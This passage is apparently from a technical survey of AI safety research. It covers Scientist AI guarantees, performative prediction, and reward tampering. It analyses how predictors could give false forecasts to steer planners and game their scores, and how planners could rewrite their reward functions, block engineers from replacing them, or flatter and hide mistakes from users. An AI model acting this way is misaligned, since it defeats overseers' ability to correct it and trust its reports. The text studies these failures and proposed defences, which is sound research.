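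The designers name a harmful event in advance, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. These probabilities come from the posterior, so a hazard that the data do not reveal does not count.

They then sort predictors into *loss bands*, each containing predictors that are about equally far from the posterior. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

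probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is that the dangerous fraction is at most C × R in every band, so the average over all the bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the limit would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small using the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies a Scientist AI checks for safety. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 misjudged replies to each user, for a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

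They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the result in the illustration depends mostly on it. A predictor that underestimates the harm of gradual persuasion could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and if 1% of a band had that fault, R would be at least 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely with little increase in loss.

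The appendix also gives a more detailed limit for a single band, exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ). The support for the various quantities differs:

| Quantity | What it measures | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C × R | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor | Proved, if a finite C exists |
| R | Largest dangerous fraction in any band before training | Argued from the number of coordinated errors that harm requires |
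| C | How much training can multiply that fraction | Argued from the lack of any signal about consequences |
| dΨ | Rarity of a harmful pattern of errors within a band | Assumed; proved only for a special case with errors spread evenly in all directions |
| log N | Number of different harmful patterns, on a log scale | Expected to be much smaller than dΨ |
| K_μ | Extra weight that random initialisation gives to harmful patterns | Assumed to be limited |
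| K | How well features such as gradients single out dangerous predictors | Expected to be small, and partly testable |

The proof of the main theorem does not use consequence-invariance. A training process that rewarded harm could also satisfy the inequality, with an enormous C. Invariance is only a reason to expect C to be small, so the theorem's value depends on how good a reason it is.

A simpler result does not need C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. That condition is also an assumption, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk. The result also does not rule out dangerous predictors arising during training, before the predictor gets close to the posterior. The theorem is meant to address that possibility.

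Experimenters could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow band. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, since dangerous behaviour may be hard to detect. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Neutrality and the choice of prior

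Consequence-invariance prevents a predictor from favouring one future over another only when the prior treats them alike. In the random walk, suppose the prior assigns probability 1 to the system releasing the forecasts that steer the marker to 3. The mirror shuffle then no longer preserves prior probabilities, and the posterior can predict and favour the steering while still counting as consequence-invariant.

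Bengio and colleagues accept this, and point out that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior. They propose a broad prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, and assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to bring about a particular outcome. This should make an accidental preference for some elaborate outcome unlikely. But the length of a model's description depends on the language used to write it, so the designers' choice of language could still favour some futures.

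### Retraining on a changed world

Each training run uses a fixed dataset, but the last predictor's forecasts or a planner's actions may have influenced events in the next dataset. If a forecast of 0.2 raises the failure rate from 20% to 26%, the new records will show the 26% rate. Bengio and colleagues argue that such events enter only as ordinary records in a later run, so they never reward the predictor that caused them. The new records could be useful if they include the forecasts, because they would show how depositors respond to them.

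This is a good reply for a single training run, but customers also choose between predictors. Suppose a bank regulator awards a contract each year to the forecasting company with the lowest error. Even if every company followed the training rules, the contracts would still tend to go to those whose forecasts made banks more predictable. If the other companies then copied the winners, the market would work much like population-based training. Under Bengio and colleagues' description of consequence-invariant training, deployment results must not shape the selection of future predictors, but a developer that follows this rule cannot easily make its customers follow it.

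### Goals in human text

A predictor might also pick up goals from its data. People often write to persuade or to get something, and a model that learns to continue their text may learn to do the same. The Scientist AI's designers therefore want to convert most text into records of who said what. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn more about the people making the claims from these records, without necessarily treating the claims as true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as plain facts.

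A second network, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that could account for each record. When someone makes a claim, one of the suggestions must be that the claim is true. The predictor estimates the probability of each suggestion and learns from how well the suggestions explain the data.

Since plain facts will be rare outside mathematics and science, the predictor might learn to treat "this is true" as meaning "people say this". Bengio and colleagues expect otherwise, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many contexts, while a separate explanation for each statement would be far more complicated. This argument is persuasive for the shape of the Earth but less so for a widespread prejudice, because a shared bias can also explain many statements at once. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor's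 answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question.

### An optimiser inside the network

Training could also produce a network that contains an *inner optimiser*, a process that pursues a goal that is not part of the training objective. Such a network might predict accurately almost everywhere and give false reassurance only when that served the inner optimiser's goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors does not matter to their theorem. To cause harm, an inner optimiser would have to make coordinated errors, and networks that do so already count towards R. They also expect the Explainer to expose any goal that the network can express in words. They acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words, so the problem of eliciting what it knows is only partly solved.

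The theorem covers inner optimisers, but the argument that R is small is weakest for them. A single goal could produce thousands of coordinated errors, just as a single misjudgement about persuasion could. These errors may raise the loss only slightly if they affect a tiny share of the training questions. To limit this problem, Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm.

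C is uncertain too. If networks with inner optimisers are better at general reasoning, training could favour them for their accuracy alone, without any signal about consequences. Bengio and colleagues allow that such an accidental link could exist, and suggest comparing predictors with the same loss to check whether features such as gradients or the curvature of the loss distinguish the dangerous ones. If these features do, training could be concentrating on dangerous predictors.

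### From a rule about code to a symmetry

The informal requirement is that training give no explicit signal about consequences, and the formal one is that training treat shuffled predictors alike. Bengio and colleagues argue that the formal requirement implies the informal one in a standard kind of case. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, and an objective scores the first higher only because that predictor brings about one of two equally probable events. A shuffle that swaps the events should reverse the ranking, but an objective that met the formal requirement would give each predictor the same score after the shuffle as before, so this objective cannot meet it.

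Bengio and colleagues do not show the converse, that removing every explicit signal makes training invariant. They expect training to be invariant if it gives equal weight to each question and its shuffled version. Equal weighting makes the objective symmetrical, but it is less clear that the updates are symmetrical too. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, and the network may learn about "north" faster than about "south" because of how it represents the words. Bengio and colleagues call the formal requirement strong and hard to test from outside, and say they may eventually want to relax it.

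Training can produce an incentive that the objective leaves out. Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learning agent an objective that counted only immediate rewards, yet in a third of the runs a correlation in its data led it to act as though later rewards counted. The comparison with the Scientist AI is imperfect, because the agent learned from the results of its own actions, which the Scientist AI design forbids within a training run.

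Outside assessments of the full argument are still scarce. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports critics' doubts about whether the approach would be technically solid in practice and whether it would arrive in time to matter. The interview, which came out two months before the proof, also describes two kinds of experiment that LawZero plans. One is to train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other is to fine-tune existing models, which would give results sooner but lose the mathematical guarantees, because those models have already learned from ordinary human text.

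## Does a predictor stay honest when its forecasts decide the action?

In the examples so far, forecasts changed events through the people who read them, such as a bank's depositors. Forecasts can also change events through a planner that gets a forecast of each action's result and takes the action with the best forecast result. The evaluator can then score only the forecast for that action, because nobody learns what the other actions would have led to.

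Forecasting the outcome of each action separately solves one earlier problem. A public forecast of a severe epidemic may lead a government to impose the social distancing that prevents it, so perhaps no single forecast would come true. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be correct whatever the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a causal graph guarantees that a correct forecast exists exactly when the action d-separates the forecast from the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. However, the correct forecast may not score best.

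### The forecast that nobody checks

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. The predictor has learned both probabilities, and the evaluator uses squared error.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected squared error | Planner's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The predictor does better by falsely reporting 0.05 for A, which leads the planner to choose B and lose five-sixths of its successes. The evaluator tests only the forecast for B, which is exactly right, so the predictor's record looks perfect.

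```
forecasts for A and B ----> action ----> outcome ----> score
          |                   |                          ^
          |                   +--------------------------+
          |                                              |
          +----------------------------------------------+
```

The action has a direct arrow to the score because it determines which forecast the evaluator checks. The paths from the forecasts through the action to the score admit a control incentive on the action, and a calculation confirms that the incentive is present. If the forecasts stay at 0.05 and 0.1 but the planner takes A, as it would if they were honest, the expected error rises from 0.09 to 0.5425.

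An honest forecast of probability q has an expected error of q(1 − q), so the predictor has an incentive to lead the planner to the action whose success probability is furthest from 0.5, whether that action usually succeeds or usually fails. If A succeeded 95% of the time, the expected error would be 0.0475, and the predictor would have no incentive to steer the planner away from it. The conflict arises when the best action has an uncertain outcome and a worse one fails reliably, as with an experimental operation on a patient who will almost certainly die without it.

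Economists encountered this problem in decision markets. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed running one prediction market for each option, taking the option with the best forecast, and cancelling all bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses such a market to choose between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar and pays her for the correction. She expects to gain 2/9 of a point by leading the company to make what she believes is the worse investment.

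Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this flaw in 2010 and proved an impossibility theorem. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states the theorem for a planner that always takes the action whose forecast it most prefers. No symmetric scoring rule can then guarantee that a single predictor will both lead the planner to the best action and forecast that action honestly. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, as squared error does, so it doesn't reflect which outcomes the planner wants.

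Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that allows for planners that respond to forecasts in unusual ways. It covers any ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an outcome that is easy to predict can score better than a perfect forecast of one that is hard to predict. Squared error is such a rule, because a forecast of 0.12 for B has an expected error of 0.0904, while a perfect forecast for A has an expected error of 0.24. No such rule can guarantee that even the forecast it scores is correct, because a planner might take B only when the forecast for B is slightly wrong.

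### Trying every action sometimes

The best-known remedy is for the planner to give every action some chance of being the one it takes, and for the evaluator to divide each score by that chance. If φ(a) is the probability that the planner takes action a, and L(a) is the expected error of the forecast for a, the predictor's expected error is

Σ φ(a) × L(a)/φ(a) = Σ L(a)

where the sums run over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so the planner's choice no longer affects the expected score. Honest forecasts for A and B now have a total error of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0.05 for A raises the total to 0.5425 + 0.09 = 0.6325, whichever action the planner favours.

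The remedy requires both randomising the action and dividing the scores. Suppose the planner takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, but the evaluator does not divide the scores. Honest forecasts then have an expected error of about 0.24, and the false forecast for A reduces it to about 0.09, much as it would if the planner had not randomised.

Chen and colleagues compare the evaluator to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question she never marks. If she might mark any of them, and gives more weight to those she is less likely to pick, each student's expected grade is the same as if she had marked the whole exam.

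Their theorems concern pairs of rules, one for choosing actions and one for scoring forecasts. They call a pair *strictly proper* if the expected score of a forecast does not depend on how the planner chooses, and only honest forecasts maximise it. In a strictly proper pair, the rule for choosing actions must give every action a positive probability after every possible set of forecasts. Conversely, any rule that does this forms a strictly proper pair with some scoring rule, and all such scoring rules involve dividing by the probability of the chosen action. With a single predictor, a weaker definition of strict properness allows the planner to rule out some actions after certain forecasts. But each of those forecasts has another arbitrarily close to it after which the planner must give every action a positive probability.

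In the example, trying B 1% of the time lowers the planner's success rate only from 0.6 to 0.595, but it would be a terrible policy if B might destroy the plant. The planner can make the probability arbitrarily small, but the scores then become very noisy. Even at 1%, when B is tried and succeeds, an honest predictor's squared error of 0.81 is scored as 81. This happens about once in a thousand decisions and gives the score a standard deviation of about 2.6, nearly eight times its mean. Hudson adds that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and that a human decision-maker may not know her exact probabilities or be able to commit to a bad action when the draw selects it.

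Some designs avoid the random choice by changing what the evaluator checks. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision-maker has private evidence about an action and scores forecasts of that evidence, so she doesn't need to take the action to score them. This works only to the extent that her evidence is worth forecasting. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers a lender who asks people about loan applicants and always lends to those who seem most likely to repay. The uncertainty that remains when people give their reports can replace the random draw.

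Another approach, from Boeken and colleagues, is to score only the part of the error that the forecaster is responsible for. The gain from steering comes from the other part, the q(1 − q) that even an honest forecast incurs. If the planner repeats its decision many times, the evaluator can estimate this amount from the outcomes and subtract it. Boeken and colleagues prove that the remaining score is best exactly when the forecasts for the actions taken are correct.

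This removes the reward for steering the planner to B, but it gives the predictor no incentive to be honest, because honest and false forecasts now score the same. The honest forecasts lead to A and have an error of zero after the subtraction. The false ones lead to B and also have an error of zero, because the forecast for B is correct.

### Paying the predictor for results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a planner that asks a predictor for a recommended action and a forecast of its result, and always follows the recommendation. They call a scoring rule proper if recommending the best action and forecasting its result honestly always earns the predictor the highest expected score. They prove that, except in degenerate cases, every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the predictor shares in the planner's success, as a company might give shares to an adviser.

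For a project that either succeeds or fails, one such rule pays

m × y − m²/2

where m is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The predictor in effect buys m shares that each pay 1 on success, at a price that rises from 0 as it buys more. It does best to stop when the price equals the true probability q, so it reports m = q and expects to earn q²/2. Recommending A earns 0.18 and recommending B earns 0.005, so the predictor recommends A.

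The rule elicits only the expected utility of the recommended action. Suppose the predictor reports a false forecast of that action's result that implies the same expected utility as the true forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the two forecasts earn the same expected score under any proper rule, as long as that expected utility is strictly between the worst and the best possible and the false forecast doesn't rule out anything that could really happen. A planner therefore can't use the score to learn the risk of disaster in addition to the expected utility. Any extra reward for forecasting the details would give the predictor an incentive to recommend an action whose details are easy to forecast.

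Boeken and colleagues get around this when the planner knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. The evaluator rewards the predictor with the planner's utility plus an accuracy bonus of at most Δ. The bonus is too small to make a worse action worth recommending, but it is enough to make an honest forecast of the chosen action strictly best. This does not contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which also covers actions that are almost equally good, where any accuracy bonus could lead the predictor to recommend the worse one.

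Shares add a path to the diagram from the forecast, through the action and the outcome, to a score that rises with success, so the predictor gains from anything that raises the measured success. Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of reward. Hudson objects that shares also require the decision-maker to specify her utility function, which is hard, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes what she wants or her ability to report it honestly. The first objection seems too strong, since she only has to rate the outcome that occurs, not every outcome in advance. The second is more serious, because a predictor rewarded according to her ratings has a reason to influence them.

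With several advisers, Oesterheld and Conitzer's result implies that, in general, none of them may bet against the project, because an adviser who would profit if the project failed has a reason to recommend it.

### Predictors in competition

Hudson still rewards accuracy, but has two or more predictors compete in a zero-sum contest. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An action that makes the outcome easier to forecast helps all the predictors equally, so the benefit cancels out.

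The planner must also be *optimistic*, meaning that it uses the more favorable forecast for each action. Suppose that both predictors report 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The planner takes B and each predictor scores 0. If one of them changes its forecast for A to 0.6, the planner takes A and that predictor beats its rival by 0.5425 − 0.24 = 0.3025, so the false forecasts are unstable. Exaggerated forecasts are also unstable. If both predictors report 0.9 for B, the planner takes B, and either predictor can win by reporting 0.1 instead, because the planner still takes B based on the other's forecast.

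Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no predictor could do better by changing only its own forecast. With at least two predictors, a zero-sum score and an optimistic planner that takes the best-looking action, there is an equilibrium in which all the forecasts are honest. In every equilibrium, the planner takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the truth, and all the predictors forecast that action honestly. They gain nothing by misreporting the other actions. A companion theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum, so designers are unlikely to get these properties by accident.

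Forecasts for rejected actions can still be wrong. A planner could prevent this by taking any action on which the predictors disagree, which makes complete honesty the only equilibrium. But then even the smallest forecast error would make the planner take an arbitrary action. A safer option is to randomise only among actions that the planner would be willing to try if it knew the truth. Under some regularity conditions, the predictors then forecast all of those actions honestly, and the planner never has to risk a catastrophic one.

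Without the assumption of equal knowledge, a predictor can gain by misreporting. Suppose the first predictor knows that A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, while the second believes these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. If both report what they believe, the planner takes A, and the first predictor wins by (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09. If the first predictor instead reports 0.3 for A, the planner takes B, and the first predictor wins by (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. It gains by steering the planner to the action for which its rival's forecast is less accurate. Hudson names unequal information as the main theoretical gap, but considers it less worrying when both predictors are part of the same model.

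A designer could also split the work between two components. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result, while the other forecasts only that action's outcome and earns a score for accuracy. The forecaster cannot affect the choice if the planner commits to the recommendation before seeing the forecast. This works even if the two components have different information, but it gives the recommender a stake in the outcome.

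Hudson tested the contest in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A network predicted the outcome of every action, and a simulated planner gave higher probability to actions with better forecasts. Hudson let the training gradient run through the planner's choice so that the network could learn how its forecasts changed the action. Without the contest, the network became most accurate about the actions the planner took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the planner's utility levelled off early. With the contest's zero-sum score, accuracy improved on both measures and the planner's utility kept rising.

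In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the planner. Blocking the gradient through the planner's choice reduced the manipulation. Making a network compete against an identical copy of itself had almost the same effect, as expected from the mathematics. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced manipulation faster and further than either method. These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy environment where the competitors had nearly equal information.

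### World models trained on return

Blocking that gradient is already common in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model and uses it to choose actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the usual division, in which the policy maximises reward and the world model minimises its prediction error regardless of the task. In the Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, for example, the world model learns to predict recorded observations and rewards. The policy then trains on sequences that the model generates, and this training does not change the model.

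This separation is attractive for its effect on incentives, but engineers call it *objective mismatch* and often regard it as a defect, because a more accurate model may not lead to better actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites experiments by Lambert and colleagues on a simulated running robot, in which the correlation between a model's likelihood (how well it fits the data) and the planner's reward was as low as 0.07. They could also alter a model so that it fitted the data equally well but led to half the return. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a world model written as code matched the real system to within a billionth at every point tested, yet planning with it achieved almost none of the available return.

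One response is to weight some prediction errors more heavily than others. VaGraM, a method reviewed in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026), scales each error by how strongly it would change the estimated value of the predicted state. MuZero, DeepMind's system for board games and Atari, goes further by training its model only to predict rewards, values and the moves its search will favour, not to reproduce the board or screen.

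*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* cites MuZero as proof that a model can be trained purely for its usefulness in planning. But MuZero's training loss still measures error, so a correct forecast of a poor return scores well. The targets come from games already played and searches already done, and no gradient flows back through the choice of move. The model therefore learns about return without being directly rewarded for producing it.

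Other methods do reward the model for return. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues published a method that uses implicit differentiation, a way of calculating how a small change in the model would change the policy that is optimal for it. The method then adjusts the model in whatever direction raises the expected return. In terms of the diagram, it deletes the direct arrow from the forecasts to the score. The forecasts now affect the score only through the action and its outcome:

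```
forecasts ----> action ----> outcome ----> return
```

With return as its utility, the predictor in the first example no longer gains by leading the planner to B. Any forecasts that put A above B earn the maximum of 0.6, including the honest pair, 0.6 and 0.1, and the inaccurate pair, 0.99 and 0.98. The predictor's incentives now match the planner's, but a false forecast scores as well as a true one if it leads to the same action.

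A predictor can sometimes get a higher reward by making a false forecast. Suppose the setting that uses the least energy in Luo and colleagues' cooling plant would overheat a clinic. A predictor trained to save energy would be rewarded for forecasting that the clinic will stay cool, because the planner would then not discard that setting. The real controller's networks are trained for accuracy, so they have no such incentive. If they were trained on the planner's return instead, they could increase it by making false forecasts that let unsafe settings pass the safety check.

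Developers can produce the same effect without any gradient. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues for judging world models by the decisions they support, because scoring them on how realistic their video looks repeats the old mismatch. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but if developers keep whichever model earns the planner the highest return, they are selecting forecasts for their effects, just as the developers in the previous section did when they compared bank predictors after release.

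A designer who needs both high returns and trustworthy limits could use two models, one trained on return to rank the actions and one trained on accuracy to check them. The second model would have to learn from a fixed log, because if it were scored on the actions it approved, it could raise its score by rejecting every action whose result was hard to forecast.

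## Does the planner gain by tampering with its evaluator?

A planner with an accurate predictor may still tamper with its evaluator. If altering the program that computes the reward would raise the reward, the predictor will correctly forecast this, and a planner that takes the action with the highest forecast reward will alter the program.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a planner can cheat. It can change the reward function, which is usually a program on a nearby computer, or it can change the information that reaches the function.

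```
             +----> reward function -------------------------+
             |                                               |
             |                                               v
action ------+----> state of the world ----> reading ----> reward
             |                                 ^
             |                                 |
             +----> sensor --------------------+
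```

The designers want the planner to earn its reward along the middle path, by changing the state of the world. Reward-function tampering uses the upper path, and input tampering uses the lower path, through the sensor and its reading. Both of these paths lead from the decision to the utility, so the graph admits a control incentive on the reward function and on the sensor.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, giving them direct access to the rats' reward process. The rats pressed the button that activated the electrodes so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. A self-driving car would be tampering with its inputs instead if it found a bug that made its GPS receiver show that it had arrived, and then stopped driving.

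Exploiting a badly chosen reward function is different from tampering with it. An agent in a boat-racing game that collects bonus items instead of finishing the race has not interfered with how its reward is computed. Some changes to the function are not tampering either, since users may want to update it. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering if it breaks a condition the designers were relying on, such as the planner not editing the code. The graph alone does not show which changes break such a condition.

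The running example is a small grid in which a planner pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. If the planner passes the user, the user corrects both settings. Each setting also has a tile on the floor, and standing on the tile flips the setting. A planner that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

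### Scoring the future with today's function

Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in work published in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution gives the world model and the reward function separate jobs. The world model simulates the states that each plan would lead to, and the function in force today scores them. If S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t is the reward function in force then, a planner at step k maximises

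Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

Suppose a planner has two steps. Honest work scores 1 at each step. Rewriting the evaluation function scores 0 at the first step, but at the second step the new function gives 10 for doing nothing.

| Plan | Reward received | Score from today's function |
|---|---|---|
| Work, then work | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Rewrite, then collect | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

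A planner that maximises received reward chooses to rewrite the reward function, because rewriting it yields 10 and leaving it alone yields 2. Under the current function, the rewrite scores 0 because no work gets done in that future. Rewriting the function and then working would score only 1 under the current function.

The planner cannot affect today's function, which was in place before the planner acted, and tomorrow's function no longer has an arrow to the score. This removes the direct path from the action through the function to the reward.

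The method needs a world model that forecasts states for the function to score. A model that forecasts only rewards and values, as MuZero's does, would not be enough, because once it had learned what a rewrite does, it would forecast the reward of 10.

### Planners that foresee a new function

Scoring plans with today's function creates a new problem when someone intends to change that function. Suppose a planner has three steps, and its engineers will replace the function after the first. After the replacement, the planner will do things that today's function scores at 0. It can prevent the replacement, but doing so takes the whole first step.

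| First step | Forecast by a planner that foresees the change | Forecast by a planner that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Block the replacement | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

The planner that foresees the change blocks its engineers, while the one that ignores it carries on working and the replacement goes ahead.

For the planner that foresees the change, a longer path runs from today's action to tomorrow's function, then to tomorrow's action, and then to a state that today's function scores. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their goals for this reason. The other planner calculates as though today's function will guide all its later actions. This removes the arrow from tomorrow's function to tomorrow's action, so the planner doesn't have this incentive to preserve its function.

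In the grid, the planner that foresees changes to its function avoids both the user and the settings, and gathers rocks. The planner that ignores such changes does not avoid the user, who corrects the function, so it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

A planner that ignores changes to its function may undo its own work, pushing rocks into the goal area one day and dragging them out the next. It also does nothing to protect its function from accidents. If blocking the engineers took no time, it would be indifferent to whether it blocked them. Everitt and colleagues think whether to use such a planner depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let users change it.

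The proofs rest on assumptions that could fail in practice. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the planner's actions. If other agents could read it, a planner might rewrite the function to convince them that it would cooperate. Another is that the function scores states of the world and not future versions of itself. If the planner foresees changes to the function, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the planner might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

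The training algorithm may determine which kind of planner a developer gets. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which values each action as if the agent will choose the best available actions afterward, tends to ignore changes. Some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may account for them.

### Steering the people who train the evaluator

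Good reward functions are hard to write, so developers often train a reward model on human feedback. Everitt and colleagues' paper on safety frameworks includes a diagram of this method, in which each piece of feedback depends on the person's preferences and on everything the planner has done so far. The feedback then shapes the model that scores later states. The planner can therefore influence its own reward by influencing the person, even if it cannot change any code. It might hide a mistake from her, flatter her or keep out of her way.

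When several assistants each learn from people, each may also gain by manipulating the others' learned reward functions to change how they behave, according to *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*.

If the current reward model scores the whole plan and the planner ignores future changes to that model, the planner gains nothing by steering the feedback. But it also has no reason to ask for feedback, even when it could learn what the user wants by asking one question. The alternative is to let the planner take future learning into account but prevent it from choosing what it will learn.

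*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that help prevent tampering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the planner cannot change the reward function it expects to learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if what the planner learns depends only on facts it cannot affect.

Suppose a planner is equally likely to learn that its task is A, which would earn it 10 points, or B, which would earn it 2. It can give up one point to make sure it learns A. It expects 6 points if it doesn't interfere and gets 9 if it does. Giving up that point doesn't help the user, whichever task they had in mind.

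Now suppose the planner cannot change the even odds of learning A or B, but can swap the answers so that it learns A exactly when the user wants B. The process is unriggable because the odds stay even, but every answer is wrong. The planner would gain from the swap if, for example, task A were easy only on days when the user wanted B. Only an uninfluenceable process rules out such swaps.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build a planner that has no incentive to corrupt its feedback. In *direct learning*, the planner's utility is the reward function the user intends. The planner never observes this function and uses feedback only as evidence about it. Feedback can then affect the planner's utility only by changing its later decisions, so its only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

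This incentive is mostly good, though a planner could act on it by interrogating the user against her will. A harder problem is that the planner needs the probability of each piece of feedback under each possible intended function. It cannot learn these probabilities from data, because nobody observes the intended function directly, so the designer has to specify them. If the designer gets them wrong, the planner may treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

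The other design uses a *counterfactual reward function*, the function that would have resulted if the planner had followed some fixed, safe policy. As with the counterfactual oracle, the design uses a twin network in which the planner's real actions have no path to the function that scores them. The designer no longer has to specify what feedback means, but the predictor must estimate how people would have updated the function in a situation that never arose. The planner may also ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the safe policy.

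Everitt and colleagues worked out what an optimal planner of each kind would do in the grid:

| What the planner maximises | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Received reward | Sets both settings to +1 and collects everything |
| Today's function, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Today's function, ignoring changes | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
| The intended function (direct learning) | Goes straight to the user, then gathers diamonds |
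| The counterfactual function | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |

The last two designs require a lot of work from their designers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* acknowledges that uninfluenceable learning requires designers to specify a great deal rigorously in advance. For example, if the planner learns by asking a parent, someone must define "asking" and "parent" in terms the planner cannot manipulate.

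As a fallback, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the planner ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. If the process starts causing problems, the user can then replace it with one that always returns the current function, and the planner will have no reason to resist.

### Reward from an estimate of the world

None of these designs prevents input tampering, because an unmodified reward function can still receive misleading inputs. In another version of the grid, the planner sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest image of the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the planner can in effect tape a picture of a diamond to its camera lens. The current reward function, applied to the predicted images, gives this plan the maximum score.

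As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the reward should depend on the state of the world as the agent's own model estimates it, not on what the agent observes. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues for this by introspection. People judge how things are going by a mental picture of the world built from their observations, so they would not choose to live in a box that showed them pleasant illusions.

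Suppose the predictor gives a 10% probability that there is a diamond in the goal area. A working camera shows a diamond 95% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. If the camera shows a diamond, the estimate rises to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If the predictor accounts for the picture taped to the lens, the estimate stays at 0.1, because the camera would show a diamond whether or not one is there. Taping the picture therefore raises a reward based on the image to 1, but a reward based on the estimate stays at 0.1.

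The protection therefore depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor mistook the picture for a real diamond, its estimate would be 0.68. A predictor that kept making this mistake would learn to predict diamonds after every visit to the tile where the pictures come from, and the planner would go there.

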